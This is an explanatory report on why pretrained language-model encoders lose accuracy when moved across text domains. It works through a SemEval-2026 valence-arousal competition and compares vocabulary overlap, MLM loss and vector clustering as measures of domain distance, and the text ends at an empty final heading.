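# Why pretrained language-model encoders lose accuracy across text domains, and whether domain-specific pretraining restores it

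## What pretrained encoders are, and two kinds of domain mismatch

A pretrained encoder is a language model that reads a whole text in both directions and turns it into vectors, lists of numbers that another program can use to classify the text, tag its words or search for it. It does not generate text. Google's BERT (2018) is the best-known example, and its successors include RoBERTa (Facebook, 2019) and ModernBERT (2024). Developers train an encoder on a large general collection of text, then adapt it to a task with labelled examples, often only a few thousand. The adapted model can work well on one kind of text and poorly on another. A model adapted on restaurant reviews will usually rate "The food was excellent" correctly. But the same model may well label the post "Closing our reactors was a disaster for the climate" as anti-nuclear, although the author is defending nuclear energy.

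That post is invented, but researchers have documented what leads to the error. *StanceEval 2026* (2026) covers a competition in stance detection, the task of judging whether an author is for or against a named target. One of the main failures it lists on Arabic texts is that encoders trained on sentiment took positive words as support and missed the irony. Negative words mislead too. *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media* (2019) examines tweets about climate change, of which 50% are negative in tone while 59% support the target. One tweet labelled "favour" calls climate change the biggest terror threat in the world. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) gives the opposite case, a set of tweets about atheism in which 60% are positive in tone and 63% oppose atheism.

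Nuclear energy is a difficult target for the same reason. *Curating corpora with classifiers* (2023) scores tweets about clean energy word by word, using a list that counts both "nuclear" and "waste" as negative. But in the English data of *DimStance* (Becker, Yu and colleagues, 2026), annotators' ratings of the attitude towards nuclear energy average 6.37 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive). Nuclear energy is the most frequent target in that data, with 230 of 4,211 cases. An encoder is far less crude than a word list, but it can learn much the same association when fine-tuned on reviews.

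### How an encoder works

A tokenizer first splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words stay whole and rarer ones are broken up, so "decommissioning" might become "decom", "mission" and "ing". BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 pieces and ModernBERT's has 50,368. A vocabulary poorly suited to a field produces longer sequences, though the difference can be small. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) compared three tokenizers on US Supreme Court opinions. ModernBERT's tokenizer produced sequences 1.9% longer than those from a tokenizer built for legal text, and RoBERTa's produced sequences 3.7% longer.

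The encoder gives each piece a starting vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smaller ModernBERT has 22 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers. Each layer updates a piece's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors on both sides of it. After the last layer, "plant" in a text about reactors has a different vector from "plant" in a text about gardens.

Pretraining sets the weights that do this mixing, and it needs no human labels. The usual task is masked language modelling (MLM), in which the training program hides some pieces at random and the model predicts them from the rest. Take the sentence "The waiter was rude but the soup was excellent." It has ten pieces, counting the full stop. Suppose the program puts a mask symbol in place of "rude". The words to the left, "The waiter was", leave almost anything open, but "but" and "excellent" on the right point to a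 fault. From the vector h at the masked position the model computes a probability for every piece w in the vocabulary:

p(w) = exp(h · e_w + b_w) / Σ_v exp(h · e_v + b_v)

Here e_w is a vector for the piece w, b_w is a constant for that piece, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If "rude" has probability 0.20, the loss at this position is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. Training changes the weights slightly so that the probability rises; at 0.40 the loss would be 0.92. The MLM loss of a text is the average loss over its hidden pieces.

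An encoder whose pretraining text contained little about nuclear waste might have trouble predicting the hidden word "casks" in "Spent fuel sits in dry casks beside the reactor". If it gave the word a probability of 0.002, a made-up figure, the loss would be 6.2. A high average loss on a body of text is therefore one sign that the text differs greatly from the encoder's pretraining text.

BERT's developers hid 15% of the pieces. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues hid 30% when they trained ModernBERT (*Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, 2024), because work after BERT had found 15% suboptimal. They also dropped BERT's second pretraining task, predicting whether one sentence follows another, which added computation without improving accuracy.

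Before an encoder trained to fill gaps can judge reviews, a developer has to add a small classifier on top. The classifier takes one vector for the whole text, usually the one for a special token at the start, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per label, adds a bias for each label, and converts the results into probabilities. With three labels (positive, negative, neutral) and a 768-number vector, this adds 3 × 768 + 3 = 2,307 weights to the 149 million in the smaller ModernBERT. Fine-tuning then runs labelled examples through the whole model and adjusts all the weights. If the judgement concerns one named thing, the developer appends its name to the text. In *LogSigma at SemEval-2026 Task 3*, for example, Hikal, Becker and Gipp (2026) feed in a review, a separator and then the aspect to judge, such as "service". They also replace the classifier with two outputs that predict numerical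 scores.

Training on the labelled examples changes the encoder as well as the classifier, so the encoder can learn to rely on any feature that predicts the label in those examples, including features that don't predict it in other text.

### What BERT, RoBERTa and ModernBERT were built on

BERT's pretraining text contained about 3.3 billion words, 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia and 0.8 billion from a collection of books. RoBERTa's developers kept both sources and added news articles, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and story-like text from a web crawl. The total was about 160 gigabytes, roughly ten times BERT's data. Warner and colleagues trained ModernBERT on two trillion tokens (the pieces described above) of mainly English web documents, code and scientific literature. Stammbach puts this at roughly 500 times BERT's amount.

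Anyone can list the sources of BERT's and RoBERTa's pretraining text and say what is missing. BERT's text, for example, contains hardly any tweets, customer reviews or court opinions. Warner and colleagues name kinds of text in ModernBERT's pretraining mixture but do not itemise it, so its coverage of a field has to be inferred from how the model behaves. Stammbach does this for law. ModernBERT improved on tasks about US court opinions after further pretraining on such opinions, which suggests that its original mixture held little case law. The inference is reasonable, but inspecting the corpus would be more reliable, since a model might also gain from a second, more concentrated pass over text of a kind it had already seen.

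### Why encoders are still in use

Large generative models have drawn most of the attention since 2022, but encoders are still in use, mainly because they are cheaper and faster to run. The two ModernBERT models have 149 and 395 million weights, while many generative models have tens of billions, and they run on ordinary graphics cards. This makes them suitable for jobs that require a label or a vector for each of millions of documents. Search is the largest such job, including the step that finds passages for a generative model to draw on. When Warner and colleagues wrote, more than half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were encoders for retrieval. Other encoders route queries between systems or detect toxic prompts before they reach a chatbot.

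Stammbach notes that data a public defender submits to a commercial model could lose its legal privilege and become subject to mandatory disclosure. A small model run on the office's own machines avoids this problem.

The loss of accuracy is also not always large. On English posts about the environment, Hikal and colleagues averaged three fine-tuned copies of a RoBERTa-type encoder and got an error of 1.473. Becker and colleagues' best fine-tuned model on the same test, a generative model with 70 billion weights, had an error of 1.468.

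### What counts as a domain

Researchers usually use "domain" to mean a body of text from one source, such as Yelp reviews or EU legislation. Texts from different sources tend to differ in topic, genre, style and formality at once. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, object that this definition is vague. "Medical text" may mean research papers or conversations between doctors and patients, which share little besides their topic, and a single web crawl contains many styles and topics.

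Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) tested whether encoders learn to distinguish text domains without being given domain labels. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five sources (film subtitles, medical documents, EU law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals), averaged BERT's vectors over each sentence, and had a clustering algorithm sort the sentences into five groups without the source labels. When they named each cluster after its most common source, 88% of sentences were in the right cluster, compared with 15% for random assignment. Many of the mistakes were understandable. For example, a line from the legal corpus, "Viruses and virus-like organisms", was grouped with the medical texts, and a subtitle about a high priest was grouped with the Koran.

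In this report, a domain is a body of text with its own topics, genre, style and source. Encoders represent real differences between domains, but the source label captures these differences only roughly. For example, environmental posts on Reddit differ from restaurant reviews in subject, vocabulary, how people argue and how often they are sarcastic. When a model fails on a new domain, a single score doesn't show which of these differences caused the failure.

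### Pretraining mismatch and training-set mismatch

An encoder is pretrained on text, fine-tuned on labelled examples, and then used on target text, which can differ from the earlier text in two ways. In pretraining mismatch, the target text differs from the pretraining text. In training-set mismatch, it differs from the labelled examples. Either mismatch can occur without the other. Guo and Yu (2022) make the same distinction in *On the Domain Adaptation and Generalization of Pretrained Language Models*, between adaptation from pretraining to a task and adaptation from a labelled source domain to a target domain.

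| | Labelled examples near the target text | Labelled examples far from the target text |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining text near the target text** | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on labelled news articles, for use on other news articles | An encoder pretrained on tweets, fine-tuned on film reviews, for use on tweets |
| **Pretraining text far from the target text** | BERT, fine-tuned on labelled court opinions, for use on other court opinions | BERT, fine-tuned on restaurant reviews, for use on Reddit posts about nuclear energy |

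More unlabelled text from the target domain addresses the mismatch in the lower row, and labels from the target domain address the mismatch in the right-hand column. A developer who confuses the two may use a lot of computing time on further pretraining when a few hundred labelled posts would have helped more.

Some evidence suggests that better pretraining alone does not remove training-set mismatch. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) compares fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa across sentiment domains. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on larger and more varied text, scored higher on the domain it was fine-tuned on, but its gap on the hardest transfer was wider than BERT's. The paper's explanation is that richer representations also make it easier to exploit shortcuts specific to the training domain. Part of the wider gap may simply reflect RoBERTa's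 higher starting score, which leaves more room for a drop.

*Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?* (2026) kept its encoders frozen and trained only the layers on top, using methods meant to adapt a sentiment classifier from one domain to another. On film reviews, every model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 (F1, where 1 is perfect). On financial text, RoBERTa scored 0.748 and FinBERT, an encoder pretrained on financial text, scored 0.731. FinBERT did considerably better without the adaptation methods, one of which suppresses features that differ between domains, and those features were what made FinBERT useful. Its lower score therefore doesn't show that pretraining on the right domain is useless when the labels come from the wrong one.

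Labels can also change meaning between domains, which the table does not show. In a restaurant review, a negative tone nearly always means a negative opinion of the restaurant, but in the climate tweets above, it often goes with support for the target. No amount of pretraining on text from the new domain will correct a classifier that learned the first pattern and is applied where the second holds.

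### Transfer drop, and domains that are simply harder

The obvious way to measure the damage is to compare a model's score on its own domain with its score on a new one. This can mislead badly, because some domains are harder for any model: the texts are shorter or more ironic, there are fewer labelled examples, or people themselves disagree about the right answer. Transfer drop avoids most of the problem by staying on the target domain throughout. Write S(A→B) for the score on domain B of a model fine-tuned on labels from domain A. Then

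transfer drop = S(target→target) − S(source→target)

For error measures, where lower is better, the two terms change places.

Aharoni and Goldberg trained one German–English translation model per domain and tested each on all five domains. These models are not encoders with classifiers, but the same calculation applies. They were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The law model scored 59 on law and 2.7 on the Koran, a fall of 56.3 points. But a model trained on the Koran itself scored only 15.9 there, so 43.1 points of the fall reflect a harder test and 13.2 are transfer drop. On medical text, the law model scored 21.7 and a medical model scored 56.5, a transfer drop of 34.8 points. This drop is much larger than the one on the Koran, although the law model's raw score is eight times higher.

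Even S(target→target) is not an upper limit. The Koran model was trained on only 17,982 sentence pairs, and a model trained on all five domains scored higher on Koran text, at 20.9. When target labels are scarce, a low score may be due to the shortage as much as to the text itself.

Transfer drop is also a poor measure of pretraining mismatch. Both models being compared start from the same encoder, so if that encoder represents the target text poorly, both scores fall and much of the effect cancels out in the subtraction. Detecting pretraining mismatch requires keeping the labelled examples fixed and changing the encoder, for example by comparing a general encoder with a copy further pretrained on domain text.

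Published comparisons often report only the raw gap. Hikal and colleagues fine-tuned the same English encoder separately on restaurant reviews and environmental posts, and its error was 1.104 on the reviews and 1.473 on the posts. Each copy had labels for its own task, so the difference doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from reviews to posts. The posts may be harder to score. Becker and colleagues found that when annotators rated how positive an attitude was in these English posts, their individual ratings typically differed from the group's average by 1.7 points, compared with 0.9 points for Chinese posts on the same subject.

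## A worked case: from restaurant reviews to environmental and political stance

Scores on reviews and scores on political posts are hard to compare because they usually come from different tasks with different labels. SemEval-2026 Task 3, part of a yearly series of competitions in language analysis, avoids this by setting the same prediction problem on both kinds of text. Its review track covers restaurants, laptops, hotels and company financial reports in six languages, and its stance track covers the environment and politics in five (Yu, Becker and colleagues, 2026). Forty-two teams described their systems in papers, and ten of them entered both tracks.

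### Valence, arousal and the error measure

A system receives a text and a target named in it, and returns two numbers between 1 and 9, valence and arousal. Valence is how negative or positive the opinion of the target is, with 5 as neutral. Arousal is how intense the opinion is, from calm to excited. For "The food was excellent", the correct answer for "food" is a valence of 8.00 and an arousal of 8.12. For "Very poor build quality", the correct answer is 2.25 and 8.12, because the opinion is just as intense but negative.

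Stance texts receive the same two scores. An English post welcoming the power lines that can carry solar and wind power once coal plants have closed scores 7.75 and 7.62 for "solar and wind resources". A German party's statement that the domestic intelligence service should be dissolved scores 2.10 and 7.20 for the service. Five annotators rated each target, and the correct answer is the average of their ratings.

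The organisers scored systems by root mean squared error (RMSE), where lower is better:

RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ [ (V̂ᵢ − Vᵢ)² + (Âᵢ − Aᵢ)² ] )

V̂ᵢ and Âᵢ are the predictions for target i, and N is the number of targets. The formula adds the two squared errors, so a system that is off by one point on both scales for every target scores 1.41.

Squaring the errors makes a few large misses count heavily. *NCL-BU at SemEval-2026 Task 3* (Wu, Rusnachenko and Liang, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer advises skipping "this place" and walking to another café with "insanely good coffee". The encoder predicted a valence of 7.38 for "place", but the correct value was 2.88. This error adds 4.5² = 20.25 to the sum, while the error for "coffee" adds 0.90. The encoder had compressed the whole sentence into one vector, and praise for the other café dominated it.

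### The texts and the annotators

Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) built the review data in *DimABSA*, and Becker and colleagues built the stance data. The table lists the main datasets. A case is one target in one text. Disagreement is the typical distance between one annotator's rating and the group's average, listed for valence and then arousal.

| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | Training cases | Disagreement |
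|---|---|---|---|---|
| English restaurants | ACOS, an older review dataset | Yelp | 3,659 | 1.54 / 1.88 |
| English laptops | ACOS | Amazon | 5,773 | 1.55 / 2.29 |
| English environment | EZ-STANCE, an older stance dataset | Reddit | 2,059 | 1.70 / 2.20 |
| Chinese restaurants | SIGHAN-2024, an older review dataset | Google Reviews, PTT forum | 8,523 | 0.59 / 0.76 |
| Chinese laptops | Mobile01 forum | Mobile01 forum | 6,502 | 0.83 / 1.07 |
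| Chinese environment | Threads | Threads | 1,091 | 0.93 / 0.90 |
| German politics | Party statements | Party statements | 1,335 | 1.06 / 1.82 |
| Nigerian Pidgin politics | X | X | 1,118 | 2.13 / 2.88 |
| Swahili politics | X | X | 1,622 | 2.96 / 2.89 |

The review track also has Japanese hotel reviews, Japanese and Chinese financial reports, and Russian restaurant reviews with translations into Tatar and Ukrainian. The English stance dataset is the only one of the stance datasets whose training and test texts come from different sources.

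### What the encoders scored

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned three multilingual encoders, XLM-R, RemBERT and LaBSE, separately on each stance dataset. On English environmental text, RemBERT scored 1.993, XLM-R 2.005 and LaBSE 2.288, while a fine-tuned Llama-3.3 70B, Meta's generative model, scored 1.468. The encoders were much closer to Llama on Chinese environmental text, where Llama scored 0.679, LaBSE 0.715, XLM-R 0.747 and RemBERT 0.795.

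Each model was trained on stance labels in the test language, so the English scores show weak performance on environmental text but are not enough on their own to show that transfer from reviews failed.

Lee and colleagues tested only large generative models on the review data, so the encoder scores here come from competition entries. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller version of XLM-R on each of five review datasets and scored 1.486 on English restaurants and 1.456 on English laptops. Hikal and colleagues ranked first on both with a RoBERTa trained on tweets, scoring 1.104 and 1.241.

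The large-model errors in the two dataset papers are not comparable. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.3 70B to write its two scores as text and report an error of 2.524 on English restaurant reviews. Becker and colleagues gave the same model an output layer that produces numbers directly and report an error of 1.468 on English environmental posts. The output method probably accounts for much of the difference, so the lower error is not good evidence that the posts are far easier for the model.

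### Why the raw error misleads

An RMSE of 0.7 is better when the correct answers vary widely than when they lie close together. A useful baseline is a system that ignores the text and always predicts the average valence and arousal, because its RMSE equals the spread of the correct answers.

Neither dataset paper gives that figure, but it follows from what they publish, which is the share, mean and standard deviation of the positive, neutral and negative cases. If group k has share w, mean m and standard deviation s, and M is the overall mean, then

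variance = Σ wₖ (sₖ² + (mₖ − M)²)

In the English environmental data, 49.8% of cases are positive (mean valence 7.053, standard deviation 0.679), 11.3% are neutral (4.979, 0.305) and 38.9% are negative (2.841, 0.747). The overall mean is 5.18. The variance of valence is then

0.498 × (0.679² + 1.872²) + 0.113 × (0.305² + 0.202²) + 0.389 × (0.747² + 2.340²) ≈ 4.335

The same sum for arousal gives 1.469, which brings the total to 5.804. Always predicting the average would therefore give an error of √5.804 = 2.41. RemBERT's squared error is 1.993² = 3.972, so it explains 1 − 3.972/5.804, or about 32%, of the variance. Llama's squared error is 2.155, so it explains 63%.

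Chinese ratings lie much closer to the middle of the scale. Their variance is 1.088 for valence and 0.197 for arousal, or 1.285 in total, so always guessing the mean would give an error of 1.13. LaBSE has an error of 0.715 and explains 60% of the variance, while Llama has an error of 0.679 and explains 64%. The LaBSE encoder is therefore close to Llama in Chinese, though it is far behind in English.

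For English restaurants, 71.1% of cases are positive (7.327, 0.645), 9.2% neutral (5.016, 0.290) and 19.7% negative (3.007, 0.804), with an overall mean of 6.26:

0.711 × (0.645² + 1.063²) + 0.092 × (0.290² + 1.248²) + 0.197 × (0.804² + 3.257²) ≈ 3.467

Arousal adds 0.977, so the total is 4.444 and guessing the average gives an error of 2.11. The next table applies the method to all nine datasets, with the share of variance explained in brackets. The XLM-R column uses Wu and colleagues' smaller model for reviews and Becker and colleagues' larger one for stance.

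| Dataset | Always guessing the average | XLM-R | Llama-3.3 70B with a numerical output | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English restaurants | 2.11 | 1.486 (50%) | – | 1.104 (73%) |
| English laptops | 2.07 | 1.456 (51%) | – | 1.241 (64%) |
| English environment | 2.41 | 2.005 (31%) | 1.468 (63%) | 1.473 (63%) |
| Chinese restaurants | 1.26 | 0.955 (43%) | – | 0.926 (46%) |
| Chinese laptops | 1.33 | 0.751 (68%) | – | 0.610 (79%) |
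| Chinese environment | 1.13 | 0.747 (57%) | 0.679 (64%) | 0.547 (77%) |
| German politics | 2.27 | 1.667 (46%) | 1.415 (61%) | 1.342 (65%) |
| Nigerian Pidgin politics | 2.64 | 1.732 (57%) | 1.157 (81%) | 1.102 (83%) |
| Swahili politics | 2.88 | 2.054 (49%) | 1.859 (58%) | 1.796 (61%) |

XLM-R has almost the same raw error on Swahili politics as on English environmental posts, but it explains 49% of the variance in the Swahili data and only 31% in the English. English is its worst stance dataset, even though the language has plenty of pretraining text. Multilingual BERT, the organisers' encoder baseline, scored 2.699 on the English posts, which is worse than guessing the average.

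The correction also resolves an apparent conflict between two system papers. Wu and colleagues conclude that valence is harder to predict than arousal, because their errors on English restaurant reviews were 1.11 for valence and 0.98 for arousal. Hikal and colleagues conclude the opposite from correlations, which averaged 0.84 for valence and 0.55 for arousal over 15 datasets. In the restaurant data, the variance is 3.467 for valence but only 0.977 for arousal. A constant guess would therefore get about the same arousal error as Wu and colleagues, while their valence predictions explain roughly 64% of the variance.

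These percentages are approximate, because the published spreads describe whole datasets and the errors come only from the test portion. The English environmental figures mix EZ-STANCE texts with Reddit texts, and the restaurant figures cover 8,040 cases, including some from the competition's other subtasks. If the spread in the English environmental test set were 2.2 instead of 2.41, RemBERT would explain 18% of the variance and Llama 55%. The gap between the two models would remain, but differences of a few points between datasets mean little.

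### Teams that entered both tracks

Nine teams have scores on both English restaurant reviews and English environmental posts. Comparing these scores is fairer than comparing separate baselines, since each team probably used similar methods on both. All nine had a higher error on the posts, by 0.41 on average. Part of this gap comes from the wider spread of the environmental ratings, which raises error by about 14% for any system that explains the same share of the variance in both domains. Adjusted for this spread, the nine teams' systems explain on average 64% of the variance for restaurants and 51% for the posts.

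In Chinese, unlike in English, all eight teams that entered both the restaurant and environmental tasks had a lower error on the environmental posts. Their predictions explained 57% to 77% of the variance for the posts, against 21% to 44% for the restaurant reviews. So environmental stance is not always harder to predict than reviews, and the English gap must come from something particular to the English data.

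### What could explain the English gap

The most plausible cause is the change of source between training and test. XLM-R explains between 46% and 57% of the variance on the four stance datasets that keep the same kind of source, and 31% on the one where the source changes. The Chinese reviews fit this pattern. XLM-R explains 68% of the variance on the laptop reviews, which all come from one forum, and 43% on the restaurant reviews, where the source changes.

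Wu and colleagues also held out a fifth of the training data and tested their models on it. Error was higher on the official test set than on the held-out texts when the test set came from a new source: 1.486 against 1.340 for English restaurants, 1.456 against 1.108 for English laptops, and 0.955 against 0.673 for Chinese restaurants. The two errors were similar when the source stayed the same, at 0.751 against 0.803 for Chinese laptops and 0.539 against 0.512 for Chinese finance.

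But the organisers also released small English development sets from the same new sources as the test sets, and the errors there were only 1.063 for restaurants and 1.105 for laptops. Similarly, Hikal and colleagues' error on the environmental posts was 1.086 on the development set and 1.473 on the test set, although both came from Reddit. So a new source does not always raise the error, and two samples from one source can differ by as much as 0.4.

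A shortage of labels can't fully explain the English environmental results, though more labels would probably help. The English set has 2,059 training cases, against 3,659 for restaurants. But the Chinese environmental set has only 1,091, the fewest of all, and the encoders still explain 51% to 60% of the variance there.

Reviews also cover fewer subjects. Lee and colleagues sorted restaurant targets into 18 categories, five of which account for 97.9% of cases. Laptop targets fall into 148 categories, and the top five account for 37.2%. In the English environmental data, the ten most frequent targets make up about 21% of cases. A narrow range of subjects should make a task easier, and Hikal and colleagues did explain more variance on restaurants (73%) than on laptops (64%). But the smaller XLM-R did equally well on both, and the winning encoder explained about as much variance on the environmental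 posts (63%) as on laptops (64%).

Annotators disagreed about as much on the posts as on laptops, and more than on restaurants. Combining valence and arousal gives a disagreement of √(1.696² + 2.195²) = 2.77 for the posts, compared with 2.76 for laptops and 2.43 for restaurants. Disagreement therefore can't explain why XLM-R scored 51% on laptops and 31% on the posts.

The disagreement figures can't be used to calculate the lowest score a system could reach. If the five annotators erred independently, their average would still be off by half the combined disagreement, or 1.39 for the posts and 1.22 for restaurants, and no system could score lower. But the best restaurant entry scored 1.10. Annotators probably differ partly in steady habits, such as always using the ends of the scale, and a model can learn how those habits affect the average. Lee and colleagues also discarded outlying ratings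 before averaging.

### Valence is not agreement

The labels in the stance track differ from those of ordinary stance detection. Annotators rated valence, which the guidelines of Becker and colleagues define as how positive or negative the expressed opinion is, and did not mark whether the author was for or against the target. "Climate change" has an average valence of 3.12 over 157 English cases. Many of these posts express concern about the urgency of the problem, and a stance dataset could well label them as favouring the target, as with the climate tweets described earlier. In one Chinese post, the author complains that government support for green transport is still insufficient. That support has a valence of 4.25, which is slightly negative, although the author evidently wants more of it.

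Valence means roughly the same thing in both tracks, so a change in what the labels mean can explain little of the gap between them. If the task were to identify who is for and who is against, that change would add to the gap. In this respect the competition is a fairly easy test for an encoder trained on sentiment, and such an encoder ranked first on the English environmental dataset.

### Whether training on reviews helped

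A simple calculation gives one cost of moving from reviews to posts. Suppose a system has learned only the average restaurant rating, a valence of 6.26 and an arousal of 6.90, and predicts it for every environmental post. Its squared error is the variance of the posts plus the squared distance between the two averages:

5.804 + (6.264 − 5.181)² + (6.899 − 6.478)² ≈ 7.156

The RMSE is 2.68, compared with 2.41 when predicting the average of the posts themselves. A real classifier would also use the text, but Wu and colleagues found that their encoder's predictions leaned towards the positive average of its training reviews. On English restaurant reviews, its error was 2.43 for targets with a valence below 3 and 1.09 for those between 7 and 9. Negative cases make up 20% of the restaurant data and 39% of the environmental data, so the same bias would reduce accuracy more on the posts.

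Hikal and colleagues tested transfer between the two tracks to decide whether to start their stance models from models already trained on reviews. Based on the results, they skipped the review stage and fine-tuned a separate encoder for each language. This is evidence against the idea that training on review labels first helps, at least for this design. The team NTNU-SMIL listed "same-language transfer" as part of its stance system and came second on German politics and on Chinese environmental posts, but we can't tell from the ranking how much of that was due to the transfer rather than the team's other choices.

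The choice of encoder had a larger and better documented effect. For English, Hikal and colleagues used a RoBERTa trained on tweets and then on tweet sentiment, and its error on the environmental posts was 1.473, against 2.005 for XLM-R. Some of the gain came from letting the model learn how much weight to give valence and arousal, and from averaging three training runs. Together these two steps cut the error on the development set by 8%, from 1.180 to 1.086. If they cut the test error by the same proportion, the encoder alone would have had an error of about 1.60 and explained 56% of the variance, still far above XLM-R's 31%.

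It is harder to tell which property of the encoder was responsible because, unlike XLM-R, it specialises in English, was trained on many tweets, and had already been trained to classify sentiment. Hikal and colleagues report that, over the whole competition, choosing an encoder for each language beat using a single multilingual one by 8.2% on reviews and by up to 28.5% on stance texts, but that comparison also changes several properties.

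Their weakest result was on Chinese environmental posts, where a general Chinese RoBERTa scored 0.646 and came seventh. They suggest that an encoder suited to reviews may not carry over to stance text, though the score was still better than the fine-tuned Llama's 0.679. YangS_team won on that dataset with a score of 0.547. It also used an encoder, the multilingual mDeBERTa, with markers around the target and an average over five models. None of the three teams that won a stance dataset used an encoder pretrained on climate text, such as ClimateBERT, or on political text, so the competition doesn't directly measure what such pretraining would add.

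## How far a domain lies from the pretraining text

Pretraining an encoder on climate or political text is worth the computing time only if a general encoder performs poorly on such text. To predict this, researchers have measured the distance between an encoder's pretraining text and the target domain, hoping that a larger distance means a larger loss of accuracy. They have compared the two vocabularies, measured the encoder's MLM loss on the target text, and checked how cleanly the encoder's sentence vectors separate by domain.

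### Shared vocabulary

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, compared RoBERTa's pretraining text with biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles and Amazon reviews. They sampled 50,000 documents from each domain (150,000 for reviews, which are short) and listed each domain's 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as "the". RoBERTa's original corpus is not public, so they built a stand-in from books, stories, Wikipedia and news. With V_P as the word list of the stand-in and V_D as that of the domain,

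overlap = |V_P ∩ V_D| / 10,000

*Recognising Biomedical Names* (2021) reports an overlap of 27.3% for biomedical papers and 19.2% for computer science papers. So only about 1,920 of the 10,000 most frequent words in computer science papers were on the stand-in's list. News and reviews overlapped with it much more. The overlap for news was high partly because the stand-in and the news domain both drew on RealNews. But RoBERTa did learn from a lot of news, which made up 76 of the roughly 160 gigabytes of its pretraining text, according to *RoBERTa* (2019).

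Vocabulary overlap is quick to compute and needs no model, but it is crude. "Cell" counts as shared whether it means a phone or a unit of living tissue, and the 10th most common word counts the same as the 9,900th. Jensen–Shannon divergence solves the second problem by comparing how often each word occurs in the two bodies of text. The survey *Domain Divergences* (2020) cites work from 2012, before pretrained encoders, in which this divergence predicted drops in the accuracy of sentiment classifiers. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which the divergence between BERT's pretraining text and the genres of an inference benchmark did not predict BERT's scores, though they add that this may be an isolated finding.

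### MLM loss on the target text

Gururangan and colleagues also measured RoBERTa's MLM loss on unseen documents from each domain. They measured it again after pretraining the model on that domain for another 12,500 steps, about one pass through the domain's text.

| Domain | Vocabulary overlap | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 27.3% | 1.32 | 0.99 | −0.33 |
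| Computer science papers | 19.2% | 1.63 | 1.34 | −0.29 |
| News | high | 1.08 | 1.16 | +0.08 |
| Amazon reviews | high | 2.10 | 1.93 | −0.17 |

The typical probability that the model gave to the correct hidden word, exp(−loss), was 0.34 for news and 0.12 for reviews. RoBERTa's loss was 1.19 on a sample resembling its pretraining text, so news was slightly easier for it than that sample.

The two measures give different results for reviews, which share much of their vocabulary with the pretraining text yet have the highest loss. This is likely because loss depends on both how unfamiliar a text is and how unpredictable it is. In "I bought this for my [hidden]", the missing word could be "son", "kitchen" or "car", and the model can't learn which from more training. Reviews are also short and give the model little context. Even after continued pretraining on 24.75 million Amazon reviews, the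 loss was still 1.93, higher than RoBERTa's starting loss on any other domain.

The fall in loss under continued pretraining is a better guide to distance because it compares two models on the same text, which is also why transfer drop is better than a raw gap. By this measure, reviews (0.17) are closer to the pretraining text than computer science papers (0.29) or biomedical papers (0.33), which fits the vocabulary overlap. The 0.17 may be an underestimate, because the review corpus had only 2.1 billion tokens, while the others had 6.7 to 8.1 billion. The larger drawback is that developers get this figure only after doing the training it was meant to help them decide on.

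Loss also depends on the direction of the comparison. After continued pretraining on news, RoBERTa's loss on reviews rose only from 2.10 to 2.16, but after continued pretraining on reviews, its loss on news rose from 1.08 to 2.27. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that cross-domain loss can be a noisy predictor of how similar two domains are.

A high loss also doesn't mean that a classifier will fail. Without any further pretraining, RoBERTa scored 95.0 (F1) on the sentiment of IMDb film reviews. A model that can't guess the hidden word "toaster" can still recognise "terrible", and a film review usually contains several such clues. RoBERTa scored only 65.1 on predicting whether readers found an Amazon review helpful, so a single distance for "reviews" can't account for both scores. The comparison is imperfect because the loss figures come from Amazon reviews and not from IMDb, but the gap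 between the tasks is very large. Vocabulary overlap was a better indicator of where continued pretraining would help, since accuracy rose most on computer science papers, the domain with the least overlap.

### Clusters of sentence vectors

The third measure uses the encoder's own vectors. In the clustering experiment described earlier, Aharoni and Goldberg fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which groups the sentence vectors into overlapping clusters. Purity, the share of sentences in the right cluster, was 88% for BERT, 79% for RoBERTa and 54% for word2vec, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context. RoBERTa beats BERT on a wide range of tasks, so low purity is not a sign that an encoder handles the domains badly.

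The mistakes indicate that the clusters reflect form as well as subject. Misplaced sentences averaged 11.6 tokens, against 20.5 for the whole collection. Of the 597 sentences wrongly placed with the software manuals, 340 contained numbers. The subtitle cluster attracted sentences with personal pronouns or question marks, which are common in conversation.

Purity describes how far domains lie from each other. To learn how far they lie from the pretraining text, a developer would have to add a sample of that text. Purity also sorts sentences into groups without measuring how much they differ. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) uses mixture models to produce a graded score. Its test compared a reference collection covering ten subject categories with a second collection, whose categories were replaced one by one with categories outside the reference. The score fell by about 0.0096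 per replaced category for scientific papers and 0.0093 for Wikipedia. The score therefore tracks a known change in content, but the experiment did not check whether any classifier lost accuracy as the score fell.

Raw encoder vectors are also poor at fine distinctions. González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak (2025), in *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy*, tested MPNet, an encoder about the size of BERT, on grouping Reddit posts. Its averaged vectors scored 37.4 out of 100. One round of further training to give similar vectors to passages from the same scientific abstract raised the score to 55.9, although the abstracts had nothing to do with Reddit. Vectors that separate EU law from film subtitles may therefore fail to separate posts about nuclear energy from other posts on the same site.

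### When the encoder knows none of the words

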